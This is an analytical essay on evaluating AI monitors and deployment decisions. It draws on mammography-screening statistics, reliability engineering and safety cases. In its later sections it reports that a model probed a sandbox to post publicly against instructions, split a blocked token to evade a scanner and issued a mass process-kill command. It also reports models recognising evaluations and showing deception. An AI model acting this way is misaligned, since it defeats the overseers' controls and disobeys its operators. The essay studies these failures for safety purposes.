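Decision referral is a version of the three-zone policy for clearing, reviewing and blocking, except that the software never makes the final decision to recall. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a German system with two separate models. One is designed for high sensitivity and labels about 60% of examinations normal. The other is designed for high specificity and selects the most suspicious 1.5% as a "safety net". A radiologist first reads these suspicious examinations without help. The software shows a warning and marks the suspicious area only if the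 radiologist dismisses the examination, so the warning can't influence the first judgement.

AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports an earlier test of decision referral on past mammograms. Decision referral had a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 94.4%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for the average radiologist working alone, and 84.6% and 91.3% for the software alone.

In breast screening, using AI as one of two readers halves radiologists' first readings, but the software and the remaining radiologist may disagree more often than two radiologists would. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found that cases needing arbitration fell by 21% in one study and rose by 305% in another. Even without extra arbitration, the saving may be modest. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing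 AI*, estimate that replacing one reader in Norway would free only 4.5% of the working time of radiologists at breast centres, because they spend most of their time on work other than reading screening mammograms.

### Why a negative predictive value above 99% proves little

When failures are rare, any negative predictive value looks good, and breast cancer screening is an extreme case. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) applied an AI model called Mirai to 114,229 past mammograms from one American centre. Doctors diagnosed cancer within a year in 864 cases, or 0.76%, so clearing women at random would give a negative predictive value of 99.24%.

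At one cut-off, Mirai would have cleared 75% of the examinations with a negative predictive value of 99.74%. The number of cancers shows more clearly that this is much better than chance. The cleared group contained 223 cancers, while a random group of the same size would have contained about 645. Mirai would still have cleared a quarter of all the women with cancer. The pass ratio is 0.34, which is weak evidence of health by the usual bands.

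Lower cut-offs clear fewer women and make each pass much more informative:

| | Cut-off 0.02 | Cut-off 0.05 | Cut-off 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations cleared | 10% | 36% | 75% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.97% | 99.88% | 99.74% |
| Cancers among those cleared | 3 | 49 | 223 |
| Pass ratio | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The negative predictive value hardly changes across the table, while the pass ratio changes by a factor of ten. The pass ratio in the first column is a rough estimate because it is based on only three cancers.

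### Weighing lost cancers against avoided recalls

Researchers usually test a rule-out device by simulation. They take mammograms that radiologists have already read and count a woman as recalled only if the radiologist recalled her and the software would not have cleared her. This assumes that radiologists would judge the remaining examinations as they did before. Under that assumption, sensitivity can't rise and specificity can't fall, so the two figures alone can't settle whether the change is an improvement.

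Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, combine them by giving a weight to each kind of error:

- Relative utility = benefit of finding a cancer instead of missing it ÷ benefit of clearing a healthy woman instead of recalling her
- Net gain, in false recalls = false recalls avoided − relative utility × cancers lost

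They infer the weight from how often radiologists already recall women. In European data, once a programme recalled 3.2% of women, it took about 112 further recalls to find one more cancer. If radiologists have chosen that recall rate sensibly, they must consider finding one more cancer worth about 111 false recalls. For American radiologists, who recall more women, an earlier estimate is 162.

We can apply the method to a simulation based on 122,969 Norwegian mammograms. For every 10,000 women, ordinary double reading recalls 320, of whom 61 have cancer and 259 do not. If the software first clears 70% of the women, radiologists recall 120, of whom 53 have cancer and 67 do not. The change avoids 192 false recalls but misses 8 cancers that double reading would have found. If missing one cancer is as bad as 111 false recalls, the net gain is 192 − 111 × 8, or −696, so the change does harm.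 It would break even only if missing one cancer were as bad as 24 false recalls.

Clearing fewer women costs less, but every version in the simulation has a negative result:

| Share cleared unread | Cancers lost per 10,000 women | Their weight in false recalls | False recalls avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 111 | 59 |
| 50% | 3 | 333 | 107 |
| 70% | 8 | 888 | 192 |

These sums leave out the reading time saved, which is the main reason to use a rule-out device. Hovda and colleagues allow one minute for a reading and an hour of a radiologist's time for a recall. Clearing 70% of 10,000 women saves 14,000 readings, or 233 hours. That time is worth at most 233 false recalls, because a false recall also causes worry and unnecessary tests. Adding it to the 192 avoided gives at most 425, less than half of the 888 lost. At 30%, the same calculation gives up to 159 gained against 111 lost.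 That difference is too small to show a net benefit, because the published rates are rounded and the one lost cancer could be nearly two.

At 70%, Fan and colleagues' index of expected utility falls by about 10%, which they describe as a relatively small loss. But the index is zero for a programme that recalls nobody, so this fall means losing about a tenth of the net benefit of reading mammograms at all.

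### Cancers that radiologists would have missed anyway

Bernstein and colleagues object that the relative utility is hard to define and may be hard to justify on economic or ethical grounds. They prefer to count missed cancers directly, in three ways. The gross count includes every cancer among the cleared women. The net count leaves out those that the radiologists had also missed. The adjusted count then subtracts any additional cancers that radiologists would find because they have fewer examinations to read.

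At the 0.05 cut-off, the gross count is 49. The radiologists had missed 19 of these cancers, so the net count is 30. They had also missed 129 cancers among the examinations that Mirai would not have cleared. If they now found 30% of those, they would find 39 more cancers, which is more than the 30 lost. Bernstein and colleagues therefore estimate that clearing 36% of examinations would cause no additional misses overall.

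That estimate depends on the 30%, which they chose as an illustration. If radiologists found only 10% of the cancers they had missed, clearing would cause 17 additional misses. They would need to find 23% to break even. Radiologists might improve because they have more time for each case, or because they know that the software didn't clear it. They may also be more alert when cancer is more common, but removing the low-risk examinations raises the base rate only from 0.76% to 1.1%. In the search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, a tenfold rise in the base rate cut misses by about half, so it would be surprising if such a small rise cut them by 30%.

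The two methods can be combined, assuming radiologists do not improve. At the 0.05 cut-off, clearing avoids 2,444 false recalls and loses 30 cancers. That is 81 false recalls avoided for each cancer lost, below the American weight of 162. At 0.02, it avoids 593 false recalls and loses two cancers, a ratio of about 300, so clearing the lowest-scoring 10% looks worthwhile even on that assumption.

### The German study

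Eisemann and colleagues followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the viewer.

After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7–30.8%). Recalls were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The adjustment matters because some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations already labelled normal, then switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group.

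Much of the benefit came from flags. The safety net flagged 2,233 examinations that radiologists had dismissed. The radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the whole difference between the groups.

The study provides much less evidence about clearing women without a radiologist reading their examinations, because radiologists still read every examination labelled normal. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 of these examinations. The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the normal label had been final, a scenario they call fictitious. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

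The 20 cancers may understate how many would be missed if examinations labelled normal skipped human review, because the readers could see the label. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal and 30 seconds on those with no label. In the control group, where the software computed labels but radiologists did not see them, they found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations it labelled normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. This difference is what one would expect if a "normal" label made readers less watchful, but it is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce, and examinations were not randomly assigned to the groups.

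Neither count includes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. In the control group, the software gave a normal label to 53% of examinations and to 25 of the 1,202 cancers found, which suggests an excellent pass ratio of 0.04. But according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme found only about 70% of cancers in 2011–2016. If that still holds, about 515 more women in the control group will receive a diagnosis later. Another AI product correctly classifies about half of such cancers. If the German software did the same, it labelled the other half normal as well as the original 25, which makes about 283 of 1,717 cancers and a pass ratio of 0.31.

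The later diagnoses will take two to three years to collect. Some of the study's authors work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

### Simulated clearance and actual clearance

Sossavi and colleagues combined 13 studies covering about a million examinations. In studies where AI decided how many people would read each examination, the programmes found 1.02 times as many cancers as ordinary reading did (confidence interval 0.98–1.07) and recalled 11% fewer women. Most of these designs cut first readings by 44–70%.

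Every design in the analysis that cleared women without a human reading their mammograms was a simulation on past mammograms. The simulations' cancer detection results agree closely, partly because each team chose a cut-off that would preserve detection. Only seven of the 13 studies used a cancer registry to look for later diagnoses among women who had not been recalled.

More recent studies ran the software on new patients, but they also kept people involved. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a British study of 10,889 women that used AI live as an additional reader. The AI flagged 1,345 examinations that two human readers had cleared. Senior readers reviewed them, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. The researchers only simulated the time-saving use, in which the AI would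 replace the second reader whenever it and the first reader both cleared an examination. Combining the two uses would raise detection by 10.4% and cut the number of readings by up to 31%, with at least one person still reading every mammogram.

The Spanish AITIC trial came closer to letting AI clear cases without human review. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI strategy treated low-risk examinations as normal without a reading, while two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Among 31,301 women, this cut the reading workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but it also raised recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* explains that every examination also went through standard double reading, so no woman depended on the software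 alone.

The strongest evidence about later cancers comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that in the AI group, one radiologist read low-risk examinations and two read high-risk ones. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports that over two years, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. With about 50,000 women in each group, that is roughly 78 and 88 cancers, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial is good evidence that using one reader for low-risk examinations did not lead to many more missed cancers.

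| Study | Proposed handling of low-risk examinations | Who read them during the study |
|---|---|---|
| German study | No reader, in the fictitious scenario | Two radiologists |
| AITIC | No reader | Two radiologists, in the standard procedure |
| GEMINI | One reader | Two readers |
| MASAI | One reader | One radiologist |

A much larger British trial, with 700,000 women at 30 sites, is now testing AI as a replacement for the second reader, but it too keeps the first (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). Evidence from live screening therefore supports using AI flags to find more cancers and AI passes to go from two readers to one, but only simulations so far support going from one reader to none.

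### Conditions for clearing without review

Four features of breast screening make it reasonable even to consider clearing women without a human reading their scans. AI monitors that check the output of other AI systems only partly share some of these features.

Screening programmes have a fairly stable population. Women in the same age range return every two or three years, and the images follow a standard format, so last year's miss rate is a reasonable guide to this year's. Even so, the results a cut-off produces can change over time. In GEMINI, the software flagged 14.6% of women for recall, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, possibly because the X-ray machines had a software update before the study began. The monitor can also change. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that an update raised the area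 under the ROC curve from 0.949 to 0.976 for cancers found at screening. Even an improvement like that can make an old cut-off wrong, because the same score may now correspond to a different risk.

The outputs that an AI monitor checks can change completely as soon as a team upgrades the model that produces them. In the mathematics tests described earlier, one checker caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Unlike tumours, models can also adapt to the software that checks them. If developers train a model against its monitor, they may remove the failures that the monitor can detect and keep the ones it can't. A team should therefore let passed cases skip review only for a specific model, monitor and kind of task, and bring reviewers back when any of them changes.

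Cancers missed in screening are usually found later, when the tumour grows, a doctor diagnoses it, and a registry links the diagnosis to the earlier mammogram. Many failures in AI output are never found this way. People will notice a program that crashes, but a wrong figure in a report may influence a decision without anyone tracing the result back to it.

AI developers have an advantage over doctors because they can fully check a random sample of passed output as soon as the work is finished. A breast screening programme can't biopsy thousands of healthy women to look for missed cancers, and a later diagnosis doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) found visible signs of cancer on the earlier mammogram in only 37 of 119 such cases. Developers don't have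 to wait three years for an answer, but they do have to pay for the audit, since misses may otherwise go unnoticed.

Screening researchers also know how well people do the job without AI. At the American centre, radiologists missed 148 of the 864 cancers diagnosed within a year, or 17%. Few teams know how often the people who review AI output miss failures, but they can measure this by planting known failures among ordinary cases.

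The last condition is a cut-off chosen specifically to rule out cancer. The German system uses one model to label normal cases and another to raise warnings. Mirai's 0.20 cut-off maximises the Youden index, which gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity, and it would clear more than four times as many cancers as the 0.05 cut-off. Many AI monitors have a single cut-off that their operators chose to keep false alarms low. Treating every unflagged case as safe uses that cut-off to rule out failures, which it was not chosen to do.

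A second, lower cut-off helps only if the monitor's lowest scores are informative. Mirai's pass ratio falls from 0.34 to 0.03 as the cut-off is lowered, so few cancers score as completely normal. If a large share of the failures a monitor should catch scored as completely normal, its ratio would level off much sooner. An operator can use known failures to check how the ratio changes with the cut-off before deciding whether any group of passed cases can skip review.

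In GEMINI, images from 4,992 women also never reached the software because of a coding error, and the software did not process another 1,260 examinations that fell outside its intended use. All these women still had two human readers. A system that clears unflagged cases would need to distinguish cases the monitor checked and did not flag from those it never processed.

### Comparing the monitor with real reviewers

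Human review misses failures too, so supporters of automatic clearance can rightly object to comparing a monitor with perfect review. A failure that reviewers would also have approved does not result from removing them, and the net count of missed cancers accounts for this.

In the running example, the 9,220 passed tasks contain 400 failures. Skipping review lets through 280 more failures if the team's reviewers would have caught 70% of them, and 120 more if they would have caught 30%. If preventing one missed failure is worth 50 reviews, reviewing all the passed tasks is worthwhile only if reviewers catch more than 46% of the failures among them (9,220 ÷ [400 × 50]). Below that rate, the team would do better to let the passed tasks skip review, even though 4.3% of them are failures.

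In some settings the monitor may already be more sensitive than the people it replaces. Anthropic's classifier, for example, blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than the human testers refused. For chest X-rays, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives an average sensitivity of 97.8% for AI and a range of 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists, depending on their experience and the disease. Those figures come from different studies, so they don't compare AI and radiologists directly.

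The comparison between reviewing passed cases and letting them skip review should use the reviewers' catch rate on passed cases, since a rate measured on flagged cases would make review seem more valuable than it is. If reviewers catch few failures, that shows only that skipping review is no worse than current practice. If the resulting failure rate is unacceptable, the team needs better review or less risky work, whether it had been reviewing passed cases or letting them skip review.

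A team can also reduce review without ending it, as MASAI did. Suppose a quick look at a passed task costs a fifth as much as a full review and catches 40% of failures, while a full review catches 70%. Quick looks at all 9,220 passed tasks cost 1,844 and prevent losses of 8,000, a net saving of 6,156. Full reviews cost 9,220 and prevent losses of 14,000, a net saving of 4,780. The quick look is the better choice on these figures, and it still lets someone notice when the monitor starts to miss more failures.

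## Deciding on deployment from a clean record

A team deciding whether to release a model has to judge how it will perform on millions of tasks that nobody has given it yet, whereas clearing a task means judging one finished piece of work. The main evidence for release is often a clean record, meaning that the model passed its tests, or that a monitor watched it for weeks and reviewers confirmed no failures.

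### The failure rate that a clean record allows

Let p be the share of cases in which the model fails, and s the monitor's sensitivity. The chance that any one case is a failure that the monitor catches is p × s. The chance of catching none in n independent cases is (1 − p × s)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−p × s × n). As in the rule of three, the 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

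- p × s × n ≈ 3
- Upper limit on p ≈ 3 ÷ (s × n)

If the monitor catches 60% of failures, 10,000 clean cases put the failure rate below 0.05%. Over ten million uses, the model could still fail nearly 5,000 times.

| Monitor's sensitivity | Upper limit after 10,000 clean cases | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 60% | 0.05% | 5,000 |
| 20% | 0.15% | 15,000 |
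| 5% | 0.6% | 60,000 |
| 0% | None | Any number |

A record can be clean even if the monitor raised many flags. With a false alarm rate of 2%, it would raise about 200 flags on 10,000 sound cases, and reviewers would have to dismiss them all. If reviewers also dismiss a tenth of the real failures the monitor flags, the sensitivity in the formula drops from 60% to 54%, and the record is consistent with up to about 5,600 failures.

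We can also rearrange the formula to find how much testing a claim needs. To show that a model will cause fewer than one failure on average in its next N uses, a team needs 3 × N ÷ s clean cases. At a sensitivity of 60%, that is five clean cases for every planned use, or 50 million for a model that people will use 10 million times.

The last row of the table applies to any kind of failure that the monitor can't detect. Suppose a monitor catches 75% of ordinary bugs but, like the single-run monitors described earlier, can't detect when the agent shows one customer another's data. After 10,000 clean cases, the team can conclude that bugs affect fewer than 0.04% of tasks, but the record sets no limit on the rate of leaks. Averaging the monitor's sensitivity across both kinds would give one limit for all failures, but it would be valid only if leaks made up the same share of the new model's failures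 as of the old one's. A team should therefore calculate a separate limit for each kind of failure.

The formula also assumes that the test cases resemble real use and that there are enough of them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get far less time to study a model before its release. Halving the number of cases doubles the upper limit, even if the report looks the same.

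### How far a pass lowers the chance of a serious flaw

Some flaws belong to the model as a whole, such as a tendency to deceive users or to work around restrictions. For these, a team wants to know whether the model has the flaw at all. Suppose the team initially thinks there is a 20% chance that it does, and runs a test that catches the flaw in half of the models that have it and wrongly fails 2% of models without it.

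The odds of a flaw start at 1 to 4, a 20% chance. A fail multiplies the odds by 0.50 ÷ 0.02, or 25, which raises the chance to 86%. A pass multiplies them by 0.50 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.51, which lowers the chance only to 11%.

A model that recognises the test may behave better during it than in real use. If this reduces the test's sensitivity to 20%, a pass is worth even less:

| | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 20% |
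|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw before the test | 20% | 20% |
| After a fail | 86% | 71% |
| After a pass | 11% | 17% |

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour, so this figure does not measure how much sensitivity the tests lost. Developers can look for such a loss by comparing how often a model misbehaves in an obviously artificial version of a task and in a realistic version of the same task. Other checks may not make up for the loss. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

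More tests help only if they miss flaws independently of one another. With a sensitivity of 50% per test, five independent passes would bring the chance of a flaw below 1%. But if 60% of flawed models recognise every test and behave well in all of them, no number of passes can bring that chance below 13%.

### What reliability engineers found

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. A common target for aircraft systems is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing could not show that software meets such a target. Even a billion hours of testing would take one computer about 114,000 years, or a thousand computers 114 years. Installing several independently written versions of the program doesn't solve the problem, because showing that the versions rarely fail together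 would take just as much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked in the same year what someone with no strong prior opinion should believe after a period without failures. Their answer, restated for separate cases instead of hours, is:

- Chance of no failure in the next N cases = n ÷ (n + N)

After 10,000 clean cases, there is a 50% chance that the next 10,000 will also be clean. The chance that the next ten million will be clean is 0.1%, even if the monitor misses nothing. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as formal proofs and experience with similar products, and concluded that this evidence could not close so large a gap.

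The same arithmetic applies to less extreme targets. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers in the United States. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Strigini, Littlewood and others later developed a partial answer, called conservative Bayesian inference. In one version, the assessor gives a probability, θ, that the system cannot fail in the relevant way at all. If it can fail, it does so at some unknown rate q. The chance that N more cases will be clean is then:

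- [θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q)^(n + N)] ÷ [θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q)ⁿ]

The assessor uses whichever value of q gives the lowest result, so they don't have to guess it. The table shows these guaranteed minimums after 10,000 clean cases, with the 1993 result for comparison.

| Starting opinion | Next 10,000 cases clean | Next ten million cases clean |
|---|---|---|
| No strong opinion (1993 formula) | 50% | 0.1% |
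| θ = 50% | at least 83% | at least 50% |
| θ = 90% | at least 97% | at least 90% |

The clean record adds a lot to the assessor's confidence about the next 10,000 cases. Over the next ten million, however, the guaranteed figure is almost exactly θ, so nearly all the confidence has to come from something other than the tests.

Nobody could defend a high θ for the claim that a general-purpose model never makes a serious mistake, but a high θ can be defensible for a narrower claim. For example, if an agent has no credentials for a company's customer database, a team may have good reason to be 90% sure that the agent can't delete it. Restricting what a system can do therefore supports claims about long-term use that no practical amount of testing could support.

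### Failures that OpenAI's evaluations missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes giving some of the company's staff a model built to work alone for long periods. During this limited, monitored use, the model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results on a public benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed the benchmark's own instructions, which asked for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access, and earlier models had given up at that point. This one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted to GitHub. A half-hour test would have recorded a pass, so the test's sensitivity to this failure would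 have been zero.

In another case, a scanner spotted an authentication token, which works like a password, and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a monitor that judged one action at a time could miss the plan.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed as low severity and restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards.

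The replays are better evidence about the old failures than about new ones, because the old failures shaped the safeguards. The severity ratings are also debatable. One "low-severity" miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage because it timed out before running. The weeks without a serious incident are another clean record. Outsiders can't use it to calculate an upper limit on the rate of serious incidents, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of sessions or the new monitor's sensitivity.

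Still, limited access exposed failures that the evaluations could not, while few people were using the model and the company could withdraw it. Some effects could not be reversed, because although OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, other participants had already seen the model's method and used it in their own entries. This disclosure of a technique for training small models did little harm, but it could have been very harmful if it had included a customer's private data.

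Internal use therefore needs its own approval. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that testing before a public release does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or inside the company. Even the tests can cause harm, as Axios notes of the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI's models carried out during safety testing.

### Safety cases

Other industries combine test results with other kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. That context can be narrow. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, so a developer can make a separate case for each group of users or each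 task.

Part of a safety case for the coding agent in the running example might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't delete live customer data | It has no credentials for the live system | Someone finds a route to those credentials |
| Bugs of the kinds the monitor can detect affect fewer than 0.05% of tasks | 10,000 clean cases at a sensitivity of 60% | An audit of passed cases finds a lower sensitivity |
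| The team can undo the damage from a missed bug | 1% of customers get each change first, and the team has rehearsed reversing it | A rehearsal fails |
| The agent's invoice totals are correct | A separate program recalculates each one | Both use the same wrong prices |

The clean record supports only the second claim. The first and third hold even if the monitor misses most bugs, and the fourth depends on outputs that a simple program can check.

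OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

OpenAI's training safety guidelines make it easier to stop a run than to approve one. According to 卜's Chinese summary, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The senior reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. A newly discovered problem that could invalidate the safety case also triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

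Separate vetoes work like parallel testing: they catch more fatal gaps but also stop more sound runs. Reviewers who all read the same document won't be independent. The dissent report is valuable because its author has to search for different evidence.

According to the summary, OpenAI also wants monitoring to be highly sensitive to known kinds of misbehaviour. The July failures were new kinds, so this standard would not have covered them. OpenAI does plan to track whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so they are evidence of what the company intends but not yet of how well the process works.

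### Stopping after a fail, expanding after a pass

A confirmed failure should be enough to halt a release. A pass should permit only a limited step that the team can reverse, and other evidence has to carry the rest of the case. An example with costs shows why. Suppose that releasing a sound model to everyone is worth 100, and releasing a flawed one costs 1,000. With the first test described above, which finds half of all flaws, the expected value of a full release is:

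- Before the test: 0.80 × 100 − 0.20 × 1,000 = −120
- After a fail: 0.14 × 100 − 0.86 × 1,000 = about −850
- After a pass: 0.887 × 100 − 0.113 × 1,000 = about −24

A pass makes a flaw less likely but does not justify a full release. Suppose the team first releases the model to 1% of users, where the gains and losses are 1% as large, and that this stage would reveal 90% of flaws. The limited release has an expected loss of only about 0.2. If it reveals a flaw, the team withdraws the model. Otherwise, the chance of a flaw falls to 1.3%, and the team can release the model to everyone. The whole plan has an expected value of about 77.

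The result depends on two conditions. First, the limited stage has to reveal at least about 22% of flaws, or the plan loses money. Second, the damage has to stay small when there are few users. If a flawed model could do the full 1,000 of damage from a single account, for example by leaking a secret, the limited stage would have an expected loss of over 100, and the team would learn about the flaw too late.

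The team can use the upper limit derived earlier to set the size of each stage. After n clean cases at a sensitivity of 60%, the failure rate is below 5 ÷ n. If the next stage has as many cases as all the earlier ones combined, the team can expect at most about five failures in it. A team that can tolerate that many can double the model's total use at each stage and get from 10,000 uses to ten million in ten stages. If it can tolerate an average of only half a failure per stage, each stage can increase total use by only 10%, and the same growth takes 73 stages. At each stage, the team also needs another way to find the kinds of failure that the monitor can't detect, such as an audit of passed cases.

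OpenAI's recent decisions broadly fit this policy. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company was delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs and evaluations provided more evidence of alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first.

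Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that adverse results led OpenAI to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra in September, shortly before its planned October launch. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. OpenAI had advertised the model as state of the art in software engineering, science and other work, but did not let those strengths outweigh the failure.

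OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that models now train without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures limit the harm from a failure that the tests missed, which a better test score would not do. But 35 seconds is too slow to stop a fast, irreversible action, which has to be blocked in advance.

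A pass after a fix deserves extra caution. Suppose a model fails the test, which puts the chance of a flaw at 86%, and the team's fix works half the time. If the model then passes the same test, the chance that it has the flaw is still 28%, compared with 11% for a model that passed the first time. If the fix also taught the model to do well on that test, reducing the test's sensitivity to 20%, the chance is 38%. OpenAI's practice of turning incidents into evaluations helps here, provided that the team keeps some of them out of training for the retest.

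### Whether anything could still win approval

A team can approve a model under this policy without proving that it is safe, which no amount of testing can do. The team needs only enough evidence for the next step, and a small step requires much less than proof. After 10,000 clean cases, for example, the team can show that the next 10,000 will probably contain no more than about five failures of the kinds its monitor detects, though it can't show that ten million uses will be free of failures.

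The team can also change the product so that approving it requires a weaker claim about the model's reliability. An AI system that proposes a delivery schedule doesn't have to be reliable if a program checks every proposal against the drivers' hours and the vans' capacity. The team needs less evidence to approve an agent that edits a copy of a project than one that edits the original. In both cases, approval depends on a check or a restriction that works even if the model has a hidden flaw.

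For some uses, the objection is still correct, and refusing approval is the right result. These are uses where one failure would be catastrophic and irreversible, and no restriction or check can prevent it. The safety case would then have to rest on a failure rate that testing can't establish. Regulators do certify aircraft software without a billion hours of testing, but they rely on detailed specifications and strict control over how engineers write and review the code. Developers don't have equivalent evidence for a language model, because they train it instead of writing its behaviour line by line.

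### The cost of stopping sound models

A false alarm that delays a useful model can also cost money and even lead to deaths, for example if the model would help doctors recognise sepsis earlier. The policy has to account for this harm. In the Bayesian example, the odds of a flaw after a failed test are 6.25 to 1, so stopping the release is better unless delaying a sound model would do more than 6.25 times as much harm as releasing a flawed one.

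A delay usually loses only part of the model's value. If a second check takes two weeks, the loss is two weeks of the model's improvement over whatever doctors use in the meantime. But delay could still be the worse error if the existing alternative is very poor and the suspected flaw is mild. In that case, the team should release the model with a warning or a restriction that addresses the flaw.

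False alarms add up when developers run many tests, just as they do when a monitor runs many checks. With 50 independent tests that each wrongly fail 2% of sound models, 64% of sound models will fail at least one. The policy therefore requires a confirmed failure. If a failure is unconfirmed, the team should pause, try to reproduce the behaviour and read the transcripts, then resume if the result was a mistake. In the Bayesian example, if a test wrongly fails 20% of sound models, a model that fails it once has only a 38% chance of being flawed. That justifies a second test but not cancelling the release.

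Continuous monitoring also takes a lot of compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* also describes OpenAI's disagreement with Anthropic over whether to pause. Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. That argument is compatible with the policy described here because it doesn't require the models to pass every test. But it relies on someone measuring how often the safeguards fail, including on kinds of misbehaviour that the company's own tests have missed.
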